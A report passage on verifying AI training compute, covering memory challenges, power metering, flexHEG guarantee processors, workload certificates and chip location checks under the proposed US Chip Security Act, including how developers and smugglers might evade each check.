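Filling the memory also erases its previous contents. Filling it would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if their drives were included. If the verifier did this regularly, a developer hiding a 116-day training run would have to secretly move the run's weights out before each erasure and back in afterwards. Declared work would have to stop during each erasure, although the developer could save its weights through the tapped cables. While declared work is running, the verifier could use a lighter test that Gloria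 Z describes, in which a GPU must quickly complete a calculation that requires the declared model's weights. A GPU that did not have them in memory would return the result too late. But a GPU could pass this test and still run a small hidden job alongside the declared one.

Power readings cover all the work a server does, declared or not, but they are imprecise. Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification hardware, aims to estimate an H100's computation from its power use to within 10%. On the site with 10,000 GPUs, 10% equals the work of 1,000 GPUs, which could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Random errors would partly cancel out over many GPUs and months of readings, but a consistent error would not. A developer could create a consistent error by declaring less efficient software than it used, so that the declared work appeared to need more power. Power readings could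 therefore expose a large hidden run, but probably not one that used only 1% of the computation.

A developer who wanted to deceive several of these checks would need one false account that fit the power readings, the network traffic and the memory challenges. Gloria Z considers this an important advantage of combining the checks. Experiments are needed to measure how much harder it makes cheating in practice.

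### Lucid's planned test

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes one such experiment. Lucid plans to install a combined system on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that will keep running its ordinary work on them. The project is due to last 18 months and has no reported results yet.

The test covers three claims: where the servers are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. A management card in each server starts before the main processor, checks the firmware of the other components and signs the power readings. The CPU and GPUs attest to their software and the loaded model. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic. Another computer in the cluster compares all of this with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt that includes the hash of the previous receipt.

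The institute will choose its attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The attacks will include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Besides the 10% target for power, Lucid wants the system to detect traffic above an approved limit and GPUs that someone has moved.

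Even a successful test would not tie a training step to a GPU. The network card commits to measurements of the traffic, not its contents, so a verifier could not later ask for a particular gradient and compare it with the record. Lucid plans to develop a way to re-compute jobs and test it in its partners' clusters, which would bring the project closer to MIRI's design.

Lucid says the system is not ready for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 GPUs. The hardest part would be putting so many devices in the path of the traffic and making sure each one is installed correctly. A cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would need them in 2,048 servers.

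## Chips designed to certify their own workloads

A network tap misses the data that GPUs in the same server send one another, and it cannot count the operations they perform. Some researchers therefore want to put monitoring hardware next to or inside the accelerator (the general term for GPUs and other AI chips). Nvidia's GPUs already contain hardware that signs statements, but only about their firmware and settings. The new designs would also sign statements about the workloads the chip runs.

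The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described an early version in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a longer study that appeared in 2025.

### The guarantee processor

In a flexHEG, a secure enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a small computer called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor inspects the accelerator's instructions and data and signs a short statement about them, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The code and weights can stay secret. The guarantee processor could also block forbidden work, but a verifier who only needs evidence doesn't need this feature.

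Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list five things the guarantee processor could measure: the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. If the processor plugs into a spare slot, its readings pass through other parts of the server, where a developer might falsify them. Petrie and Aarne prefer an interlock, which puts the processor on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator.

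An interlock has to keep up with the traffic on that path. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes over PCIe, the route to the wider network. The interlock would also encrypt the data, which takes roughly 75 operations per byte. For NVLink, this comes to

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the operations that an H100 can perform. The figure is about 11% for the memory traffic and 0.5% for PCIe. Dedicated circuits would do the encryption, so these percentages are a rough guide to the extra power and chip area.

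Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside engineers to start, because other manufacturers can already supply a replacement. Unlike the network anchor, a flexHEG card would read the GPU's memory as well as the network traffic. It would need to read the memory to distinguish GPU 7,003's work from that of its seven neighbours, because NVLink traffic does not pass through the card. In 2025, however, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly.

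The guarantee processor needs a description of each operation the accelerator should perform, such as a matrix multiplication on certain blocks of memory. The developer's software would supply these descriptions during the run, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random selection of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors. A B200 has 148 of these, so the guarantee processor could recheck about 0.7% of the results. It would have a less than 1% chance of catching a single false number, but about a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 false numbers.

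### Counting each operation once

The weights after a training step depend on every GPU in the cluster, so a separate total for each GPU does not show how much computation went into the model. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a list of operation counts, one per accelerator.

1. The operator switches the accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock creates a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
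2. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its whole list.
3. The receiving interlock adds any missing accelerators to its own list. If both lists include the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With a separate entry for each accelerator, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A list of one million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

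This method also addresses a weakness of the 2026 zero-knowledge proposal, whose counter starts at zero even if a hidden run has already trained the initial weights. An interlock would treat such weights as outside data and log their size and hash. The developer would then have to get an auditor to confirm where the weights came from, or wait before using them. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP per run and the wait is three months. A developer who tried to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by restarting from saved weights would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

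It is less clear how an interlock would obtain its own accelerator's count. It could read the GPU's performance counters, but the verifier would then have to trust the GPU. It could instead analyse the programs sent to the GPU or estimate the count from power use. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block tracks a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure would protect them all.

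### A chiplet under the memory

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes placing an open-source chiplet, a small chip that forms part of a larger package, beneath an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, and it holds weights and intermediate results. The chiplet would observe the data going in and out of the memory. It could also take snapshots of the memory, record GPU instructions and recheck a random sample of computations and transfers.

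The chiplet would not rely on the main GPU chip to report its work accurately. Because HBM follows an industry standard, one design could work with accelerators from several makers. An attacker would find it hard to remove the chiplet or attach it to a different GPU.

But the chiplet would not detect results that the GPU used and discarded without writing them to memory. Memory traffic runs at 3 terabytes per second, so the chiplet would also have to sample it instead of recording it all. And since manufacturers cannot add a chiplet under the memory of a finished GPU, the design would not work for existing clusters.

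### A workload certificate

The accelerator and the server's CPU could also certify the work themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, outlines a procedure for producing "hardware-backed workload certificates". The system software does the logging, and the procedure relies on secure boot to stop the developer from replacing that software.

1. The developer declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights and the training data. Loading the code onto the CPUs counts as declaring it.
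2. The system software logs data about the job as it runs.
3. The system software signs the log with a key that the developer cannot read.
4. The verifier later tests the log, either in a trusted execution environment or on a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and secures the machines in this cluster, while the developer controls what information leaves it.

The signature shows the log is genuine, but the declaration could still be false. For step 41,200, the developer might declare the memory holding a permitted model's weights while training a forbidden model elsewhere in GPU 7,003's memory. The developer could later move the forbidden model's weights out of the cluster disguised as ordinary output.

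The test therefore has to establish what the code did with each part of the memory. Data movements provide some clues. During training, for example, the GPUs repeatedly exchange and combine data connected with the weights, and at the end the weights are the main data to leave the cluster. Baker and colleagues list detecting deliberately disguised code and data among the unsolved problems.

A developer could also withhold an incriminating certificate. To make this detectable, each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued and sign the count together with the verifier's nonce. If GPU 7,003 has issued 412 certificates and the developer hands over 411, one is missing. Another counter could count the clock cycles in which the chip ran without approved software.

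The developer might also mix certified chips with others that log nothing. For instance, an uncertified CPU could send unlogged instructions to a certified GPU. Baker and colleagues suggest having the chips check one another's certificates before working together, or having the main CPU list every chip in the cluster.

Limited versions of such certificates already exist. Mithril Security, a software company, has released an open-source tool for certifying how a model was trained. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar product from EQTY Lab, in which hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the initial software and a session key. The session key signs any code or data that the machine loads later. Both products use existing trusted execution environments, so they share those environments' weaknesses.

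### A signature for step 41,200

A designer could combine the interlock, the operation counts and the certificate in one record:

record = signature(session number, step number, hash of data received, hash of data sent, operation counts, verifier's nonce)

The guarantee processor in GPU 7,003's enclosure would sign this with its device key. If another machine had computed the results, they would have to enter through the interlock, and their hash would appear among the data received. The verifier could re-run the step from the logged inputs and check that it produced the logged outputs. This design connects a training step to one GPU more directly than any earlier design in this report.

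The interlock would also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators could read it. For speed, each sender in Petrie and Aarne's scheme shares one key with all its recipients. An attacker who broke into one recipient could therefore forge messages from the sender. The sender could reduce this risk by occasionally signing with its private key.

The operation count would include undeclared work on GPU 7,003, because a hidden job's instructions would also have to pass through the interlock. It would not include work on GPUs without a guarantee processor.

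The device key belongs to the guarantee processor, and only the enclosure ties that processor to GPU 7,003. If the developer could move the processor to another GPU, the signature would still be valid, but the record would identify the wrong GPU.

### Firmware, manufacture and the enclosure

The guarantee processor's firmware has to be correct, and the developer must not be able to replace it. Attackers have bypassed secure boot on some chips by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks a signature. Designers can make this harder, for example by repeating the check. Other flaws come from the firmware or the circuits. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

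Updates can fix some of these flaws, but not those in circuits or in start-up code stored in read-only memory. In the worst case, the owner would have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The manufactured chip also has to match its design. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the published plans. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by scanning a different layer on each of many copies. If the factory adds the guarantee processor as a separate part, inspectors would also have to make sure nobody diverts accelerators before that stage.

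The enclosure has to protect all of this from the machine's owner. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one erases its keys or disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider the tamper-evident kind sufficient for verifying past work. Designers could build a conductive mesh into the walls and derive the signing key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that cutting the mesh would destroy the key.

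Good enclosures exist for small security devices. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. The cost per device matters because a cheater might need to open thousands.

An enclosure for accelerators also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and cope with frequent repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians could not open the enclosures, the operator would need spare accelerators inside them. If technicians could open them, an inspector would have to distinguish repairs from tampering.

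### What an open design can settle

A rival state could suspect the chipmaker of helping its own government forge certificates, as it could with Nvidia's attestation reports. A Chinese developer required to use American chips would also worry that a hidden function could leak its models or shut down its cluster. Petrie and Aarne compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The US government would have the same doubts about chips designed in China.

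Petrie and Aarne suggest dividing control. The guarantee processor could accept new firmware only if an agreed number of parties had signed it. An accelerator could also have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends building on OpenTitan or Caliptra so that all sides can inspect the design. Both are open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip on which its other security checks depend. Experts from any country can search them for flaws and backdoors, and several manufacturers could produce the same circuit.

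Publishing a circuit's design does not show that a particular chip contains that circuit or that the circuit controls anything. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. A genuine OpenTitan block might sit on the chip while other, secret circuits controlled which firmware the GPU loaded. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how the block connects to the rest of the chip, which the manufacturer may want to keep secret. An interlock reduces this problem because it treats the accelerator as a black box and checks the results independently.

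A root of trust also does not monitor training. Engineers would have to add access to the accelerator's memory, fast encryption and enough storage for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a suitable open-source block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

### A firmware update, an added module or a new chip

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of getting a guarantee processor into data centres.

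| Route | What changes | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Software on processors already in the GPU or network card | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Depends on closed hardware and the manufacturer's signature |
| Added module | A new network card or plug-in device, with an enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy | The developer may detach it or falsify its readings |
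| New silicon | A guarantee processor built into the accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years | Manufacturers cannot add it to existing chips |

Changing the leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years from when a manufacturer begins work, and the new chips would take an estimated 2.7 to 3.9 years more to displace older ones in frontier training. If work began in December 2026, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. A slowdown in chip purchases would delay it further, because the old chips would remain useful for longer.

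Ansari cites a similar estimate by Aarne and colleagues, who allow 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years overall. Under both estimates, large-scale deployment would come after 2027, the flexHEG designers' target. Even a retrofit would have met that target only if work had started promptly in 2025 and gone well.

The prototypes are much simpler than the full design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept being built from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit. It was meant as a starting point for other researchers and did not have to meet all the security requirements. A flexHEG prototype that took high-resolution power measurements also existed by April 2025, but power readings alone cannot show which training step a GPU computed. A year later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as plausible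 but needing research, a category for mechanisms without working prototypes.

Funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more generally in 2025. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside effort to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million.

The flexHEG designers concede in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this hardware may arrive too late, but argue that the research is worthwhile anyway. Less secure versions could support domestic regulation, and a small number of trusted machines would be enough for joint tests of AI models. They also expect verification to remain useful after very powerful AI arrives. Ansari argues for starting soon because a few companies currently make nearly all advanced chips, and hardware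 rules will be harder to introduce if production spreads.

These replies are more convincing for testing models than for limiting training compute. Two governments could test a model on a single trusted server, but to enforce a limit on training, they would need guarantee processors, or some other reliable check, in almost every cluster large enough to exceed the limit.

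## Chip location checks under the proposed US Chip Security Act

Guarantee processors would take years to reach most data centres. The US Congress is considering a more modest requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters of advanced AI chips provide a way to check whether the chips are still where they should be. The bill targets smuggling to China rather than training runs, but one way to comply would be to have each chip identify itself to an outside server, a capability that a training verifier also needs.

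The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of these chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia called the diversion "insignificant" in October 2026. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

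### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill applies to high-performance AI chips in export-control classes 3A090 and 4A090 and would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The original text, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for every covered chip.

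The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The rule would apply to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country.

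Despite its name, a chip security mechanism does not have to be in the chip. An earlier draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters that it can account for all its chips, if Commerce finds that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them
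- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip
- other mechanisms that Commerce approves.

One of these is enough. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, reads the March text as letting Commerce decide which one. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says that companies would choose and that Commerce could demand more. Who chooses matters to a training verifier because only the ping option necessarily involves signed evidence from the chip.

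The bill does not require a way to disable chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the act cannot be read to require a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area).

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which reportedly includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the text. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for a final vote. The act was not yet law, and its details may differ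 from the committee's version. It has a good chance of passing, because Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### One millisecond, 100 kilometres

Ping-based verification relies on a landmark, a server whose position the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its device key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply must come from nearby. GPS would be more precise, but its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are too easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

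Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres, there and back, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the chip needs some of the millisecond to sign. A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in air, in case the operator has set up a radio link. The limit would then be 150 kilometres.

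Messages also wait in queues at routers along the way. If the same exchange spends an extra three milliseconds in queues, it takes four milliseconds and the limit rises to 400 kilometres. Queuing can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. The landmark can therefore send many nonces and keep only the fastest reply. It can also compare results with other landmarks, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

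The time limit for a reply depends on how far the landmark is from the territory the check must rule out. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in less than 19 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and the mainland beyond it. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves little time for queues or signing.

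Signing could be the larger problem, since every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The Intel processor in the Google Cloud test needed 0.05 seconds to produce a report, and a GPU that took as long would add 5,000 kilometres. The verifier could subtract the signing time if it knew the chip's minimum signing time. Or the chip and the landmark could set up a shared secret key in advance and use it to authenticate the timed reply with a keyed hash, which is much faster to compute than a signature. That key would also have to stay in the GPU. In Nvidia's current confidential computing, the driver on the CPU holds the session keys, so a dishonest host could give one to a computer nearer the landmark.

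### Where the key is

The landmark locates the device key rather than the GPU itself. If a smuggler extracts the key from a GPU and ships the GPU to China, a cheap computer in Malaysia can answer in its place, and the landmark will wrongly place the GPU in Malaysia, where it is supposed to be. The smuggler can experiment on the GPU for as long as necessary but would have to repeat the extraction for each GPU, so a key that is expensive to extract might still deter large-scale smuggling.

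As long as the key stays in the chip, timing prevents long-distance relay attacks. A computer in Malaysia could forward the nonce to a GPU in China, but the round trip would take too long. The security chips in Parno's example signed too slowly for this defence. Even with a fast chip, timing would not detect a relay between two machines in the same city, so a developer with two data centres there could still carry out the attack.

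A smuggler could also disconnect the GPU from the internet or block the landmark's messages. The verifier would have to investigate when a GPU fails to respond, although this also happens when GPUs break down or sit in a warehouse.

### Feasible at a "non-trivial" cost

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. They considered pings more robust than other electronic location methods, and than inventory software, video inspections and inspections of chips mailed in by their owner.

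CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. Pings are more cost-effective than inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET's researchers describe the overall cost as feasible but "non-trivial". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was more optimistic in an earlier paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which called a version that needed only new software feasible and relatively cheap.

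The CSET researchers expect the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they warn that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. They advise letting companies try different methods before Commerce mandates any. They want a third party certified by Commerce's export-control bureau to run the ping system's servers, because a company that ran them would have a conflict of interest.

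### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, can already do part of this. It lets customers monitor their GPUs' performance across data centres. ARY News' *Nvidia testing location-tracking software to curb AI chip smuggling* (2025), relaying a Reuters report, reports that the software can also estimate a chip's location from communication delays between servers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling.

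The software was optional for customers at launch and was due to support Blackwell chips first. An honest company might use it to track its own equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. To enforce export controls, someone other than the customer would have to require the check and receive the results.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

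Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill who has designed chips, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that this is one lawmaker's account. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation.

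Foster's account is plausible, but it does not refute the industry's objection. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed with him that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and the Heritage Foundation mentions a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia may well be able to make a GPU answer a ping, but nobody has shown that landmarks could check hundreds of thousands of GPUs behind company firewalls without raising more false alarms than inspectors could follow up. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because the chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque infrastructure.

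Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The GPU could not connect until someone had verified the licence.

### The right place, an unknown job

A location check provides no evidence about what a chip is computing, however precise the timing is. Suppose GPU 7,003 is in Malaysia and answers a nearby landmark within a millisecond. Like an attestation report, the reply would look the same whether the GPU was computing its share of step 41,200 or training a secret model for a customer in China who had rented it over the internet.

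Congress seems aware of the rental problem. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, said the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Enforcing that rule would need evidence of who is using a chip, which a ping cannot provide.

The check also does not show which server a GPU is in. Moving a GPU 100 metres further from the landmark lengthens the round trip by about a millionth of a second, a difference that ordinary queuing delays easily hide. To establish that GPU 7,003 is in node 17, or even in a particular building, the verifier would still need an operator's endorsement or an inspection.

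### What a training verifier could reuse

A register of chips would probably be the scheme's most useful lasting result. CSET recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip, even after several resales. A training verifier needs the same register to know which GPUs a developer should account for. If the register recorded chips from the factory onward, it could also expose forged attestations for GPUs that Nvidia never made.

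The landmarks would let an outside party regularly send nonces to GPUs in private data centres and receive signed replies. The same connection could carry Nvidia's existing attestation reports, and later signed training records if chips could produce them. The landmarks might also reveal copied keys. If landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt sent nonces at the same moment and both received valid replies signed with the same key within five milliseconds, at least two machines would have to hold that key. A careful cheat would avoid detection by letting only one of the machines answer.

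Inspectors who already had the right to enter a data centre and count its chips could also examine tamper-evident seals, record fingerprints or check network taps. Rehman objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knew the date could move incriminating equipment out before the inspectors arrived.

How much of this would exist depends on which option companies use. An American cloud provider with data centres abroad could perhaps comply through periodic certifications, which would require neither landmarks nor inspectors. Those data centres are among the places where a training verifier would most want landmarks and inspectors. The bill also covers only chips outside the United States, so it would add no evidence about domestic clusters, where American developers do much of their training.

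A treaty would raise the question of who controls the system. Beijing denounced the three chip measures in July as they moved towards the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It is unlikely to trust a register that exists to keep chips out of China, and it would not see a server operator certified by the US Commerce Department as neutral.
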